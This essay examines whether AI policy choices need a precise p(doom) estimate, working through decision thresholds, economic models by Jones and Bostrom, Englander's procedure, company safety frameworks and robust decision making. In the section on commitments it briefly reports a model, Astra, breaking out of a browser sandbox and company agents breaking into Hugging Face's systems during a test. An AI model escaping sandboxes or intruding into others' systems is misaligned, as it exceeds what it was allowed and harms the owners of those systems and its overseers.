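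harsimony replied that in a perfect world a 1% chance of extinction would be enough to make researchers, companies and governments very cautious. Whether it should be enough depends on the price of caution. At a 1% risk, the safeguards in the example would cost 3 units and prevent an expected loss of only 0.4. If they cost 0.3 units, they would be worth having at any risk above 0.75%. So the claim that 1% is enough is really a claim that caution is very cheap compared with what is at stake. Somebody who counts many future generations may well believe that, but a finance minister may not.

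After another commenter pushed back, harsimony agreed that "precision beyond order-of-magnitude" better described what doesn't matter. The commenter had also pointed out that people don't yet agree on even the order of magnitude.

Putera asked how precise an estimate needs to be, and whether it would be enough to know that the risk is above or below some threshold. A post on AI governance had convinced him that a threshold is enough for timelines, because the right strategy depends on whether very capable AI arrives before or after about 2030, and a more exact date hardly matters. He wanted similar thresholds for p(doom), which Shulman's comment had not given. In Putera's made-up example, a country could race with less concern below 2%, should race only as a last resort between 2% and 10%, and should never race above 10%. He also noted that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had raised his estimate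 from about 5% to more than 10%, but couldn't tell whether this changed any of Carlsmith's recommendations.

For the three policies above, the planner only needs to know whether the risk is below 7.5%, between 7.5% and 30%, or above 30%. Carlsmith's change could alter her choice because it crosses the 7.5% threshold, but a move from 40% to 80% would not. She also doesn't need much precision near a threshold. If she thinks the risk is 25% when it is really 35%, she will choose safeguards and lose 24 units, when a halt would have lost 22. Mistaking an 80% risk for 2% is much worse, because she would continue and lose 80 units, when a halt would have lost 31.

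Putera singled out a model by a forum writer called Froolow for giving funders concrete advice. Froolow took Carlsmith's model of AI risk, allowed for uncertainty about its inputs, and concluded that low-risk worlds are more likely than intuition suggests. He advised funders to prepare at least two strategies, one for a high-risk world and one for a low-risk world, instead of a single strategy for a medium risk. He also wanted them to spend much more on finding out which world they are in.

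The example shows why this might be good advice. If the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 38%, the average is 20%, and safeguards are the best choice for someone who has to decide now. But they aren't the best policy if the risk is known to be 2%, or if it is known to be 38%. Finding out the true figure would be worth 2.7 units, nearly as much as the safeguards cost. Froolow thought funders should look for the answer by studying narrower questions than the overall level of risk, such as whether humanity could stop an AI that already had substantial resources from taking over.

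### How much risk is worth taking for faster growth

The costs in the three-policy example are invented, but economists and philosophers have tried to work out real cut-offs by comparing the danger of AI with its benefits. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asks how long a society should use an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but might kill everyone. He gives living people's welfare its usual economic value and counts death as zero.

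In his first model, society chooses how many years to run the AI. Each year raises consumption and adds to the chance of extinction. Society should keep going until

v = g / δ

where g is the growth rate, δ is the yearly risk of extinction, and v is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States a year of life is worth about $250,000 and yearly consumption per person is about $40,000, so v is about 6. As people get richer, v rises, because they have more to lose by dying and less to gain from another increase in income.

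Jones first assumes that every doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing. If the yearly risk is 1%, g/δ is 10 and society should run the AI for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is only 5, which is below 6, so society should stop at once. The cutoff for using the AI at all is a yearly risk of about 1.7%. Jones says he made up the 1% and 2% figures for illustration, and that the plausible range surely includes both.

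This striking case for estimating the risk first weakens when Jones changes his assumption about γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. When γ = 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, however rich people become. With γ = 2 and a yearly risk of 1%, society should run the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a total risk of 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should still stop at once, but it gives up far less by stopping than it would with γ = 1.

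His second model has a single risk at the moment when society adopts the AI. It should adopt the AI if the risk is below

1 − (welfare without AI / welfare with AI)

Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and life expectancy is 100 years. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or immediately becomes infinite, and life expectancy may also double. The table gives the highest risk worth accepting in each case.

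| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth and doubled lifespans | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and doubled lifespans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

At γ = 2 or 3, infinite wealth hardly raises the cut-off, because people soon approach the ceiling on utility. Longer lives raise it a lot, because a year of life gained and a year of life lost to extinction count in the same units. If society also gives more weight to the future, the cut-offs move further apart. For γ = 3 and infinite consumption, Jones gets a cut-off of 0.9% if AI doesn't lengthen lives and 91% if it does.

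A reliable estimate of 10% risk would therefore settle very little. At that risk, somebody with γ = 2 should refuse the AI if they expect only faster growth, but accept it if they also expect lifespans to double. Jones acknowledges that his model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting for the risk to fall. The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Many people think extinction is worse, and would want lower cut-offs. In an extension of the model, *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (2024), Tom Houlden found that allowing for economic growth without AI also weakens the case for accepting high risks.

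### How much to spend on reducing the risk

Jones then took up budgets, one of Shulman's main reasons for wanting better estimates. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI anyway, and asks what share of its income a society should spend on making it safer. As a rough comparison, the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in response to Covid-19, which killed about 0.3% of those infected or at risk, by Jones's reckoning. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per person.

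His baseline is a 1% chance of extinction, which would occur after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. A society that cared only about people now alive should spend 15.8% of GDP every year on reducing the risk. The best share is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5% and 23.2% if the risk is 2%, so a fourfold increase in the risk raises the budget less than threefold.

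Jones also works out when a society should spend nothing. This happens roughly when

ξ × T × W < 1

Some spending is worthwhile if ξ × T × W is greater than 1, where ξ is the share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate, T is the number of years available, and W is what people would pay to remove all the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some spending is clearly justified. It falls below 1 if the risk is less than about a third of 1%, or if spending is much less effective than in the baseline. Across 10 million simulations with risks between zero and 2%, the best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP, but it was zero in a third of them.

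These results partly support both sides of the "Precise P(doom)" dispute. On the baseline figures, the threshold for spending anything is well below 1%, so harsimony is right that nobody needs a precise estimate to see that some spending is justified. Shulman also favors more spending. He and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes.

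The size of the budget does depend on the estimate, but mostly when the estimate is low. If we extend Jones's formula beyond the range he considered and keep his other baseline figures, the best share of GDP to spend on safety is about 40% at a risk of 10%, 55% at 50%, and 60% at 90%. Raising the risk from 1% to 10% more than doubles the budget, while raising it from 50% to 90% adds only about five percentage points. Budgets this large shouldn't be taken literally, but the pattern makes sense because a society already spending half its income on safety would find it very painful to give up still more consumption.

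The best budget depends about as much on how effectively spending reduces the risk as on the size of the risk. If spending could remove only a fifth of the risk instead of half, the best budget would fall from 15.8% to 5.9% of GDP.

### When to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gets much higher cut-offs than Jones usually does. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks a superintelligence that did what people wanted could cure ageing. He considers only the interests of people alive today and leaves future generations for later work.

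His simplest model offers a choice between launching now and never launching. People alive today can expect another 40 years of life on average. With the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. That cut-off depends heavily on the 1,400 years. It would fall to 33% if AI added only 20 years, and to about 44% if people lived for 1,400 years but valued each future year 3% less than the one before.

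Bostrom then lets the planner wait while safety research reduces the risk. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate now (1/40), m₁ the death rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and k the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk. The model implies that the planner should launch once the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + k)

Beyond this point, more people would die while waiting than the extra safety work would save. The table shows the result for four rates of progress, with the waits that Bostrom reports.

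| Risk removed by safety work each year | Launch when the risk reaches | Wait if the risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of what remains | 69% | None | None | None | 14.3 years |
| 10% | 19% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The value of a precise risk estimate depends on how quickly safety work reduces the risk. If safety work removes 90% of the risk each year, the planner should wait between one and two years whether the risk starts at 20% or 80%. If it removes 10% a year, the wait ranges from eight months to nearly 14 years across the same starting risks. A planner might therefore learn more from measuring the speed of safety research than from another survey about p(doom).

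The decision to count only living people matters more than any of these numbers. In Jones's model, when AI brings infinite wealth but doesn't lengthen lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as society gives future people more weight. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that risks of a few per cent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that people who cared only about their own survival should accept more. Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead*, calls the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances and counts Bostrom's paper as an example of it. Bostrom said in a LessWrong reply to a reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that he would not argue that counting only existing people was the correct stance. His 97% cut-off therefore applies to one set of values, and he doesn't offer it as a recommendation.

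### Testing before deciding

Bostrom's last model comes closest to the argument for estimating first, because the planner doesn't know how dangerous the system is. She thinks the initial risk is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Once the system is ready, safety work continues, and she runs a new test each time this work cuts the risk by another fifth. After each test she can launch or keep working. She needs a rule for responding to the results, because a launch date fixed in advance can't take them into account.

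*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* compares planners with and without tests in eight scenarios. In one, testing lengthens the average wait from 3.9 years to 5.1 and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another, where safety work goes faster in the middle years, testing shortens the average wait from 6.3 years to 4.2 and raises the average risk at launch from 15.4% to 16.9%. The planner is still better off in that scenario because she no longer holds back systems that pass.

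The gains from testing range from 0.06% to 3.6% of expected welfare. The smallest gain comes after 20 years of fairly fast safety work, when the risk is usually already low and test results seldom change the decision much. Bostrom attributes the modest gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and not very sensitive. He also points out that tests help only if the people in charge are willing and able to let the results decide whether they launch. A company that has already promised investors a release date may not be willing or able to do that.

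### Estimating before becoming attached to a plan

Individuals can have the same difficulty. Someone who has campaigned for a ban for years has a reason to doubt a low estimate, and someone who has just joined an AI company has a reason to dismiss a high one as alarmist. People who estimate the risk before choosing a side face less of this pressure, although their friends' views or a general pessimism can still influence the estimate.

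Ruby Bloom gave related advice in *A Quick Guide to Confronting Doom* (2022), written within two weeks of Yudkowsky's "death with dignity" post, when many readers were frightened. Bloom told them to work out what they themselves expected to happen before reacting to other people's alarm. One way was to list specific events they did or didn't expect, as some forecasters had done when they offered public bets on AI progress. Bloom also warned against rash action, especially political campaigns, because they are often irreversible and they affect everyone else working on the problem.

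Several readers found the first piece of advice hard to follow. One had followed the debate for a long time but still couldn't judge which experts to trust on technical questions. Another agreed, and suspected that reading the right blogs could just as easily persuade someone to devote their life to climate change, hyperinflation or animal suffering. People in this position could study for years and run out of time to act before they reached an estimate they trusted.

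A third commenter suggested that, because Yudkowsky was far more pessimistic than most specialists, a newcomer might learn more by deciding how much weight to give his circle's views than by trying to master the technical arguments. The commenter thought that even a one-in-a-thousand risk was ample cause for concern, but that it was worth knowing whether the risk was nearer 10% or 90% before choosing a career.

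## The case for listing the options first

The opposite view is that the list of options has to come first, because the risk depends on what people do. An unconditional p(doom) only averages over guesses about their choices, but a planner choosing between policies needs the risk under each one, and nobody can estimate that until somebody has said what the policies are.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts once told an audience that she put the risk of AI catastrophe at 19%, but that they shouldn't take the number too seriously because she might change it the next day. Gary Marcus, in *p(doom)*, quotes her as adding that people could change many of the inputs by acting differently. For example, more research into how AI systems work internally would affect how likely developers are to make those systems do what they want.

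The averaging can make a big difference. In the University of Oxford's *We're All Playing Russian Roulette*, the philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance that humanity doesn't get through the next hundred years at about 1 in 6, counting all dangers. That figure assumes a serious effort to reduce them. Ord has compared this to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and he expects people to remove one before pulling the trigger. On that comparison the risk without that effort is 1 in 3, so anyone who reads 1 in 6 as the risk of doing nothing understates it by half.

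Some models of doom include little about policy. *Are we locked into p(doom)* describes how a group at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a tree of the assumptions behind doom arguments. The branch on what AI models can do had about a dozen parts, while the branch on the outside world had two, only one of which concerned human policy. A planner could fill in every probability on a tree like that and still not know which policy to choose.

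Yudkowsky dislikes p(doom), partly for this reason. "You want action-conditional doom," he wrote in a thread that *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* reproduces. He suggested asking people for the minimum policy that they think would prevent extinction. Several readers found his question unclear too. One asked whose policy he meant, since a UN treaty, a US regulation and an agreement among the heads of AI companies are very different. Another asked whether "prevent" meant reducing the risk to 50%, 10% or 1%. That reader prefers to estimate the chance of a bad outcome given a particular mitigation strategy and particular facts about how AI systems behave. This is much closer to what a planner needs.

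### A halt that doesn't work

In the three-policy example, a halt cut the risk by 80%. Suppose instead that it still causes a loss of 15 units but cuts the risk by only 10%. At a baseline risk of 80%, the expected loss is then 15 + 72 = 87 units, compared with 80 for continuing as before and 51 for safeguards. A higher risk estimate wouldn't justify this halt either. Even if catastrophe were certain, halting would lose 105 units and continuing would lose 100.

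The table shows how high the baseline risk has to be before a halt beats the safeguards, which cost 3 units and cut the risk by 40%.

| Share of the risk that a halt removes | A halt is best if the baseline risk is above |
|---|---|
| 80% | 30% |
| 70% | 40% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 52% or less | Never |

A planner who is certain that the baseline risk is 80% may therefore still have a lot to learn. Suppose she thinks a halt is equally likely to remove 80% or 10% of the risk. Her expected loss is 59 units with a halt and 51 with safeguards, so she should choose safeguards. If she could first find out how much risk a halt would remove, she would halt if it were 80%, losing 31 units, and use safeguards if it were 10%, losing 51. Her expected loss would then be 41 units, which is 10 lower. In the earlier example, finding out whether the baseline risk was 2% or 80% lowered the expected loss by only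 6.7 units.

A halt in one country might remove little of the risk. In *The Precipice*, a 2020 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, Ord said that if one country held off, others might run ahead and produce a similar amount of risk. He was talking about technology in general, and advised against trying to slow it down because he thought that would be too hard. A planner could list a halt in one country and a halt by treaty as separate options, because their effects may be very different.

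Which policies could work also depends on the technology. One commenter on Yudkowsky's question thought a permanent halt enforced by the United States and China might be enough if dangerous AI needs far more computing power than the largest current models. If somebody could adapt an existing model for less than $50 million, the commenter thought perhaps no policy would be enough.

The risk that would result from adopting a policy is also easy to confuse with the risk we should expect after learning that it has been adopted. Governments might agree to a halt only after a terrible accident, so news of a halt could be a sign that AI was more dangerous than people had thought, even though the halt itself could reduce the risk. Similarly, people in hospital are more likely to die than people at home, but that doesn't mean hospitals cause the extra deaths.

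### Forecasts that change what they predict

A forecast about human choices can change those choices. Michael Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, points out in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (2023) that the Montreal Protocol, a treaty on the chemicals that caused the hole in the ozone layer, largely dealt with the problem. Somebody who had warned of disaster if nobody acted would have been right, even though the disaster never came.

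A forecast of catastrophe can also make catastrophe more likely. Nielsen became frustrated with the phrase "probability of doom" after routinely hearing people at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own choices made no difference. An engineer who thinks doom is coming anyway has less reason to turn down dangerous work, and if enough engineers think this way, the risk goes up. This is plausible, but Nielsen's evidence is a set of conversations, and he doesn't try to measure the effect.

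In the three-policy example, a forecaster can find that no number she publishes would turn out to be right. Suppose the baseline risk is 80%, an effective halt is available, and the government treats any number she publishes as the baseline risk. If she publishes 80%, the government halts AI development and the risk falls to 16%. If she anticipates this and publishes 16%, the government only requires safeguards, and the risk is 48%. If she publishes 48%, the government halts development and the risk is 16% again. If she publishes anything below 7.5%, the government does nothing and the risk stays at 80%.

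She can solve the problem by publishing three numbers: 80% if the government continues as before, 48% with safeguards, and 16% with a halt. These stay correct whatever the government does. She can also say how likely she thinks each policy is, which would give an overall p(doom) for people who can't influence the choice but have to prepare for the result.

The post about Yudkowsky's thread recommends a simpler version, with separate estimates for the risk of building superintelligence soon with present techniques and the risk all things considered. A reader objected that developers won't build superintelligence with present techniques, so the first estimate could greatly overstate the danger. Forecasters who report a baseline should therefore say whether it allows for the technical progress they expect under present policies.

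Anyone who revises an estimate should also say why. Ord distinguishes two reasons why estimates of climate risk fell. People reduced the risk by keeping emissions lower than they would otherwise have been, and new evidence that the climate is less sensitive to emissions showed that the risk had been lower all along. Similarly, a fall in p(doom) is a reason to keep safeguards if they caused it, but they may no longer be justified if the danger was never as great as people thought.

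### Englander's procedure

Aryeh Englander was writing a dissertation on how to estimate these risks when Marcus quoted him. He thinks p(doom) matters only because it affects particular decisions, and his procedure starts with those decisions.

The first step is to find the decision thresholds, or cut-offs, which are 7.5% and 30% in the three-policy example with an effective halt.

The second step is to find a rough range for the risk by combining expert judgements, models and perhaps prediction markets. Englander would like to give more weight to sources with better track records or fewer obvious biases, though he was still working out a principled way to do this.

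The third step is to compare the range with the cut-offs. If the cut-offs are 10% and 90% and every plausible estimate lies between them, the planner can stop refining the estimate. Otherwise she should ask whether more research would be worth the effort.

If it would, the fourth step is to break the problem into smaller questions, so that economists can answer the economic ones and AI researchers the technical ones. Englander especially wants to find cruxes, questions where a different answer would change an expert's overall view, but he says it is often very hard to tell where experts really disagree.

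The last step is to repeat the test for each smaller question and keep dividing only those that could still affect the decision. Suppose the planner puts the chance that somebody builds a dangerous system at 60–90%, and the chance that people then lose control of it at 5–80%. Multiplying the two gives an overall risk of 3% to 72%. If she holds the chance of losing control at the middle of its range, the uncertainty about whether anyone builds the system moves the risk only between about 26% and 38%. If she holds the chance of building it at the middle instead, the uncertainty about control moves the risk between about 4% and 60%, which crosses both cut-offs. She should therefore study control first.

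Englander admits that choosing the cut-offs is much harder than describing the procedure. Breaking up the problem is hard too. He worked on a 147-page report that tried to map all the factors behind p(doom), without putting numbers on them, and the team published it before the map was complete.

His cut-offs also depend on the options. If a halt removes only 10% of the risk, it is never the best choice, so the 30% cut-off disappears. The planner therefore has to list the policies and roughly estimate their effects during the first step. If she is unsure how well a halt would work, she should treat that as one of the smaller questions, alongside those about how dangerous AI is.

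### Commitments without a probability

Some AI companies have planned ahead without estimating the probability of catastrophe. They name a dangerous capability, test their models for it, and say in advance what they will do if a model has it. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), explains why this is attractive. A limit on the probability of harm is more principled, but it is harder to tell reliably whether a system exceeds that limit than whether it has a dangerous capability.

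The first version of OpenAI's framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* of December 2023, allowed the company to keep developing a model only if its risk score was "high" or below once safeguards were in place, which ruled out "critical". The later version described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* is looser and lets the company develop a model with Critical capabilities as long as its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm during development.

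On 7 August 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, OpenAI said it couldn't rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls.

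OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September, the first time it had done so for any model. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had broken out of a hardened browser's sandbox and run commands on the underlying computer. OpenAI had delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards, and at first it gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days after confirming the rating. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt users' legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity.

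OpenAI did all this without publishing a p(doom). The definition gave it something to test for, and the company acted on a suspicion before the tests were finished. But the framework largely didn't specify how strong the response should be, and OpenAI itself decided that its safeguards were good enough for a release.

The cyber threshold also missed a serious problem. In July, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Astra wasn't involved, and OpenAI hadn't rated any earlier model as Critical. Yet OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks afterward. Developers that list dangerous capabilities in advance also need a plan for accidents the list doesn't cover.

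By 18 August OpenAI was rewriting the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) notes that most of the framework's critical thresholds date from 2023. Rules that old may well need changing, but when a company changes a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, outsiders can't easily tell whether it is fixing the rule or avoiding it.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, had a firmer trigger. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the policy paired capability levels with required safeguards, and that Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes the change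 as a move from a binary trigger to more flexible responses. An Anthropic executive said it made no sense to make commitments alone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Julia Shapero's *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (2026) quotes the company's argument that if only one developer paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the world might be less safe.

The argument about the ineffective halt also applies to a company. Anthropic's original trigger for pausing depended on its own models and safeguards, but the benefit of pausing also depends on what its rivals do. A better plan would have treated pausing alone and pausing with the main rivals as separate options from the start. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

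Anthropic may be right that a pause on its own would do little good, though it also had a commercial reason to think so. GovAI notes that company frameworks like this one served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. Any estimate of what a lone commitment achieves should therefore count both its direct effect on the race and the chance that others copy it or turn it into law.

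### Rough estimates and convenient ones

One objection to listing the options first is that nobody can sort them without some idea of the risk. A government that thought the risk was one in a million wouldn't spend a year designing a global halt. Even a capability threshold depends on a judgement about which capabilities are dangerous enough to matter. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* recommends that companies first decide how much risk is too much, use that to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds to make decisions. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) found that people who work on the problem generally agree that different types of threshold should serve different purposes, but disagree about exactly how to set them.

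A reader of Yudkowsky's thread similarly argued that the policies people think are necessary follow from what they already believe about AI. Another reader had still found it useful to start with policies. He and a friend were making no progress in an argument about the value of free speech, but they quickly agreed once he described the specific mechanisms he wanted on social media. People can sometimes agree on what to do without agreeing on why, though one argument between friends is weak evidence that this would work for AI.

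The other main objection is that people attached to a plan may adjust their estimate to suit it. Estimating first reduces this pressure but doesn't remove it. Nielsen thinks many people choose their position on AI risk by "vibe, tribe, power, and self-interest", and Yudkowsky complains that p(doom) has become a sort of astrological sign.

Publishing the cut-offs in advance could even make shading easier, because everybody would know which estimate leads to the policy they want. In the three-policy example, an opponent of the halt only has to argue that the risk is 29%. If the risk is clearly 80%, she can argue that a halt would remove less than 55% of it, which would make safeguards the better choice. That claim would be very hard to check, since nobody has tried a global halt on AI.

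Alternating between rough estimates and options deals with the first objection fairly well. Suppose a planner starts by putting the risk somewhere between 10% and 90%. She can already rule out continuing as before, since safeguards are better at any risk above 7.5%. She can then ask how much of the risk a halt would remove. If it would remove half or less, she should choose safeguards and can stop estimating. If it would remove 80%, she needs to know only whether the baseline risk is above 30%.

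Alternating doesn't prevent shading and may make it worse. Each round gives her another chance to lower the risk estimate after seeing the downsides of a halt, or to move a cut-off after seeing the estimate. She can limit this by writing down before each round which results would change her choice, and by asking someone with no stake in the answer to make the estimate. Both companies have taken steps towards outside checks. Anthropic's policy provides for external review of its risk reports, and OpenAI said it would work with government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra. But OpenAI's leaders still make the final decision on whether its safeguards are sufficient, and Anthropic revised its policy three more times in about the first three months after version 3.0 took effect.

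## Choosing a policy when the estimates cannot be agreed

An outside check on a risk estimate is useful only if the checker can tell a good estimate from a bad one. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that anyone can do this for human extinction caused by AI. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they argue that governments should not base decisions on such estimates at all.

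Narayanan and Kapoor do not object to academic forecasting or to companies using forecasts privately. But governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear the burden. A rule against releasing open AI models, for example, would burden companies and users now to prevent a speculative harm later. Narayanan and Kapoor think a liberal democracy should give those people an explanation they can examine rather than just a probability.

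### Past cases, theory and judgement

An insurer estimates a driver's risk of a crash from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. Choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by about 20%, which insurers can tolerate. For AI, forecasters have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed large numbers of people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps with the main unknowns, which are whether developers will build superintelligent AI and whether they will lose control of it.

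A good theory can sometimes make up for a lack of past cases. Nobody has seen an asteroid destroy a civilisation, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how large an impact would have to be to darken the skies and ruin agriculture worldwide. AI has no comparable theory. Some forecasters assume that human-level AI will need about as much computation as a human brain, but even if they are right, nobody could infer from that whether people could control such an AI.

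Without past cases or a theory, forecasters have to rely on judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters" debated extinction risks for months. Superforecasters are people trained in forecasting methods that work well in areas such as geopolitics. The median AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median superforecaster said 0.38%, and three-quarters said 1% or less. Few participants changed their minds, although the organisers offered money for persuading others.

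Narayanan and Kapoor object to relying on the forecasters with the best track records because, they argue, a track record reveals almost nothing about how well somebody forecasts rare events. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of everything, and another who is identical except that she never gives a probability below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first would outscore the second under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another.

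Those numbers are so large partly because the test mixes rare events with ordinary ones. Checking the rare events separately would expose a bad forecaster much sooner. If she gave 300 unrelated events a 1% chance each and none of them happened, she probably overestimated the risk, since there would be only about a 5% chance of that if her figures were right. But nobody has 300 past events that resemble extinction by AI, so this check also lacks a reference class.

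Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the published estimates are too high. People who expect AI to transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction may be more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to round up. They acknowledge reasons for underestimating too, but leave them aside because they think the burden of proof falls on people who want restrictions. This view about the burden of proof isn't evidence that the risk is low.

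### What follows if the numbers are unreliable

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and say that restrictions would probably increase the risk. They want policies that fit a range of estimates and "are on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible".

A reader replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, it is also hard to be confident that restrictions are unnecessary or would make things worse. The reader agreed that policies should have to help when the risk is negligible, but asked why they shouldn't also have to help when it is high. This is a fair objection. The unreliability of other people's forecasts doesn't show that restrictions backfire. Narayanan and Kapoor could still show this without using a p(doom), and they promised to argue for it in a later essay.

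Their test is also stricter than it sounds. In the three-policy example, safeguards lose 3 units and a halt loses 15 even if the risk is zero, so the only policy that passes is continuing as before, which does worst when the risk is 80%. Safeguards would pass if they had other benefits worth more than 3 units, such as preventing ordinary cyberattacks.

### Deep uncertainty

Researchers who advise on climate and water policy have faced similar disputes for decades. They call it deep uncertainty when experts or the people affected don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely the outcomes are, or how much each outcome matters. *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, defines the term similarly.

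People disagree about whether to expect a sudden AI takeover or a gradual handover of power to AI. Their estimates of p(doom) are also far apart, and they value future generations differently. Better data might bring the estimates closer together, but it wouldn't settle how much future generations should count.

RAND contrasts its methods with "predict-then-act", in which analysts first agree on a forecast and then choose the best policy for it. RAND blames this approach for making experts overconfident and the public distrustful. Opponents of a policy can also block it by attacking the forecast, even if the policy would work well under many other forecasts.

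The alternative is to start with a proposed policy and look for the conditions under which it would fail. This can work because people can agree on a decision without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and someone who puts it at 60% might both accept a plan that starts with inexpensive measures and becomes stricter if certain warning signs appear.

### How Robust Decision Making works

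The best-known method of this kind is Robust Decision Making, which Robert Lempert and his colleagues developed at RAND around the turn of the millennium. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes it as using computers to reach better decisions without trying to make better predictions. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, explain the procedure through an early study of climate policy by David Robalino and Lempert. (Thorstad is the philosopher who argued that a high risk can lower the value of survival.)

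The analysts first list the policies, the goals and the uncertain quantities, and build a model that connects them. Robalino and Lempert, for example, compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for energy-efficient technology, and a combination of the two. Their model simulated a varied population's decisions about energy and the effects of those decisions on the wider economy.

Next they run every policy through many possible futures. Robalino and Lempert limited each uncertain quantity to a plausible range, then used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 combinations of values that represented the whole space of possibilities reasonably well. They judged each policy by its regret, which is how much worse it does in a given future than the best policy for that future.

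The analysts then look for what the bad results have in common. Robalino and Lempert narrowed their list of uncertain quantities to the five that mattered most. The combined policy could do better than the tax alone when people's preferences varied and either new technologies became cheaper with wider use or early users learned something useful from them.

When people cannot agree on the estimates, analysts can set out the trade-offs between policies for those who have to decide. Robalino and Lempert mapped which climate policy did best for each combination of two probabilities, one for severe climate damage and one for markets that don't behave as simple economic theory assumes. Combining a carbon tax with technology subsidies did best when both probabilities were moderate or high. The probabilities still affect the choice, but people only have to agree on roughly where they are on the map.

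Finally, the analysts test their conclusion by searching the remaining possible futures for ones in which the recommended policy does badly. If they find any, they can design a better policy and run the analysis again.

### Regret in the three-policy example

The same approach works on a small scale for the three AI policies. Suppose the parties can't agree whether the baseline risk is 2%, 20% or 80%. The table gives each policy's regret in units of value.

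| Baseline risk | Continue | Safeguards | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 | 2.2 | 13.4 |
| 20% | 5 | 0 | 4 |
| 80% | 49 | 20 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 49 | 20 | 13.4 |

A planner who follows the minimax regret rule, which minimizes her largest possible regret, should choose the halt. The rule seems to avoid the dispute about probabilities, since she never has to say how likely each case is.

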